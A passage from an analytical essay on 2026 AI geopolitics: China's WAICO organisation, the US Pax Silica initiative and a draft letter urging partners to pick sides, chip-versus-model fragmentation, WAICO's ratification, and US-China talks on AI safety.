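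US partners were also hedging before the speech. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, published on 26 June 2026, quoted Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, who was in Washington for a Pax Silica event. He described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". Axios also reported that the European Union had stressed its digital sovereignty after the US government restricted Anthropic's models. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration that same month.

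Johanna Costigan of DigiChina saw the Shanghai conference as more of a recruiting effort than Indonesia's minister did. She wrote that Beijing was openly trying to win friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". She also doubted Beijing's promises of equality, and if governments in Africa and Southeast Asia share those doubts, they will probably take the training and the free models without becoming loyal to China. Her comments are better evidence that Beijing wants a following than that it already has one.

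Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues set out the disagreement most clearly. The competitive reading is that China built WAICO to set standards and make countries dependent on its technology before the UN could agree on anything binding. The complementary reading is that WAICO could work with the Global Fund for AI proposed by UN Secretary-General Guterres, because its programme of training, data and computing power for poorer countries closely matches that proposal. Graylin thought the competitive reading was right about China's intentions and the complementary reading was right about what WAICO would do. He advised Western governments to seek observer status.

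WAICO's rules would allow that. SESEC reported that any state may join and that the council can grant observer status to states that do not. Open membership does not determine who would run the organisation in practice, and SESEC was unsure whether members would simply adopt Chinese-led standards. Still, a government that wanted an exclusive bloc would have little reason to write such open rules.

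### Washington's draft letter

American officials had at first said that partners could also work with China. In January Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that he was not interested in a "purity test". "If you held everyone to that standard, you would quickly run out of friends," he added, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026).

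By August, at least some officials wanted a stricter policy. On 14 August, four weeks after the speech, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement (Martina, 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, carried in full by The Jerusalem Post). In the draft, officials urged countries to "choose deliberately" and wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They added that a Pax Silica signature "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

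The draft did not name China or WAICO, but an unnamed American official made it fairly clear that it referred to them, telling Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". The official found it hard to see how a government could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI".

The letter was for all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, but it described a commitment from the Pax Silica declaration, which only about two dozen of them had signed. The wording would have puzzled governments that had endorsed only the statement.

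Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter, or whether officials might change it first. Caixin Global, the English-language service of a Chinese business magazine, published an AI-generated summary of a September commentary by the economist Alicia García-Herrero. According to the summary, however, Singapore had received a letter by August "instructing it to choose". The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, published after the Reuters story, described the letter as still unsent, and on 5 September Fortune wrote that Washington was preparing it. The mistake may have come from the summary and not from García-Herrero.

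American officials said little publicly. The State Department told Reuters that it would not discuss "purportedly leaked internal documents". Neither the July nor the August Reuters story quotes a named American official on Xi's Shanghai speech, so readers learned Washington's view of the Chinese initiative mainly from anonymous sources. China's embassy in Washington did reply on the record, saying it opposed politicising technology and that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances".

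Chinese commentators also used the letter to blame the division on the United States. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain to split the global market in two", The Next Web reported. His criticism of the letter had some basis, since nothing WAICO had published told members to leave American-led groups. But the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian had written about building "another order" a month before anyone outside Washington knew about the draft.

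Ian Bremmer, the American political scientist who founded the Eurasia Group, called the Pax Silica initiative "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026). But he questioned whether Washington should tie it to a broader ultimatum to choose between the United States and China, because many governments were already wary of depending on the Americans and could not be sure that Trump's policies would last.

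The draft is the strongest evidence that two exclusive camps might form, but it also shows that they had not formed by August. Officials would have had no reason to tell countries to choose if the countries had already chosen. Enforcing the rule would have a downside too, because the one member it would certainly affect was Kazakhstan, whose minerals were among the reasons Washington had welcomed it.

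### Chips may divide more easily than models

García-Herrero argued in the most detail against the idea of two complete AI blocs. According to Caixin's summary of the commentary, neither grouping "is yet a settled bloc", and whether AI divides depends on the part of the technology being discussed.

She argued that hardware can split into rival blocs because governments can count chips and stop them at a border. A few countries control the machines that make advanced chips and the fast memory used with them, and Pax Silica includes several of those countries. The Netherlands is especially important because it is home to ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits on the most advanced chips.

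Models are harder to contain. Developers worldwide have already downloaded DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and nobody can recall the files. To ban these models, a government would have to police every company and programmer. García-Herrero thought such a ban would hollow out Singapore's economy and would not work anyway. She expected two separate systems of chips and infrastructure, with software moving between them. She called this the worst of both worlds, since countries would pay for duplicate equipment without gaining the security they wanted.

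The popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models supports the part about software, though the figures are unreliable. The Next Web reported three billion Qwen downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama in 2026. The same month, Chatham House put Qwen's total since its launch at nearly one billion. The two Qwen figures cannot both be right, and a download does not show that anyone used the model. But even the lower figure is far too large to come only from countries that had sided with WAICO.

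The technology does not divide as neatly as García-Herrero suggests. Graylin and colleagues found that China's leading laboratories still trained their best models largely on advanced Nvidia-class chips, which they accessed through partners abroad, because Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind. The models that reporters treated as the Chinese camp's main attraction were therefore still produced partly with American hardware. The October export draft weakens the other half of her argument, since Beijing could use such rules to withhold future models.

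Two months after the speech, Caixin's summary also put the words "no country should dominate" in quotation marks as Xi's call, although "dominate" came from the news agencies' paraphrase.

### WAICO from August to November

WAICO grew quickly at first. It had 38 members within about a month of the signing, according to The Next Web, which cited the South China Morning Post. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing planned to expand the membership vastly, mostly by adding more countries from the Global South.

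WAICO then seems to have stopped growing, at least for a while. In November China's Foreign Ministry still put the number of founding members at 38, though the total could be higher because countries that join later may not count as founders. WAICO had not clearly met Schaefer's condition of a broader range of members, because the eight countries that joined in the second half of July came from the same regions as the founders. Vietnam and Georgia add some variety, but no major Western democracy had joined.

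Ratification was slower still. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). China was the first of the 38 to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). In *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, the independent journalist Mchunu (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed more members and said China would help put the organisation into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and training in the Global South.

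Xi had announced WAICO's establishment in July, but nearly four months later, 37 of its 38 founders had yet to complete the step China had just taken. This is not a sign of failure, since parliaments often take a year or more to approve treaties. But it fits the more cautious analysts' view better than Chen's, because an organisation that is still being legally established can hardly be one of two blocs dividing the world.

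The export draft is the main later evidence for Chen's view. If China gives WAICO's members easier access to restricted AI technology, membership will start to affect what companies can buy. A government outside the organisation might then join for the technology, and Washington might ask it to leave. As of December, the Chinese and American texts were both still drafts, and neither had forced a country to choose.

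### What the US-China talks changed

The US and Chinese governments, however, moved toward cooperation, with the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the channel for AI incidents in September and Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" in November.

In July, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's forum that AI safety might be one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests were beginning to overlap, and she suggested discussing it in the bilateral dialogue. The September agreement partly supports her view, because an incident channel is useful only to governments that expect to face the same dangerous accidents.

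The talks are weaker evidence against rival blocs than they may appear, because rivals often negotiate. Graylin mentioned a precedent that speakers at the Shanghai conference had discussed, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop their warships and aircraft from provoking a clash. The two countries signed it during the Cold War and expected to remain adversaries. An arrangement for reporting AI accidents could work the same way, with each government still recruiting partners and restricting technology.

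But the talks make an American ultimatum harder to justify. The September dialogue and the November guardrails concern safety, which is also part of WAICO's stated purpose. A minister in Jakarta or Astana could reasonably ask why Washington may discuss AI rules with Beijing while its partners may not. It is too early to know whether the guardrails will lead to rules open to other countries.
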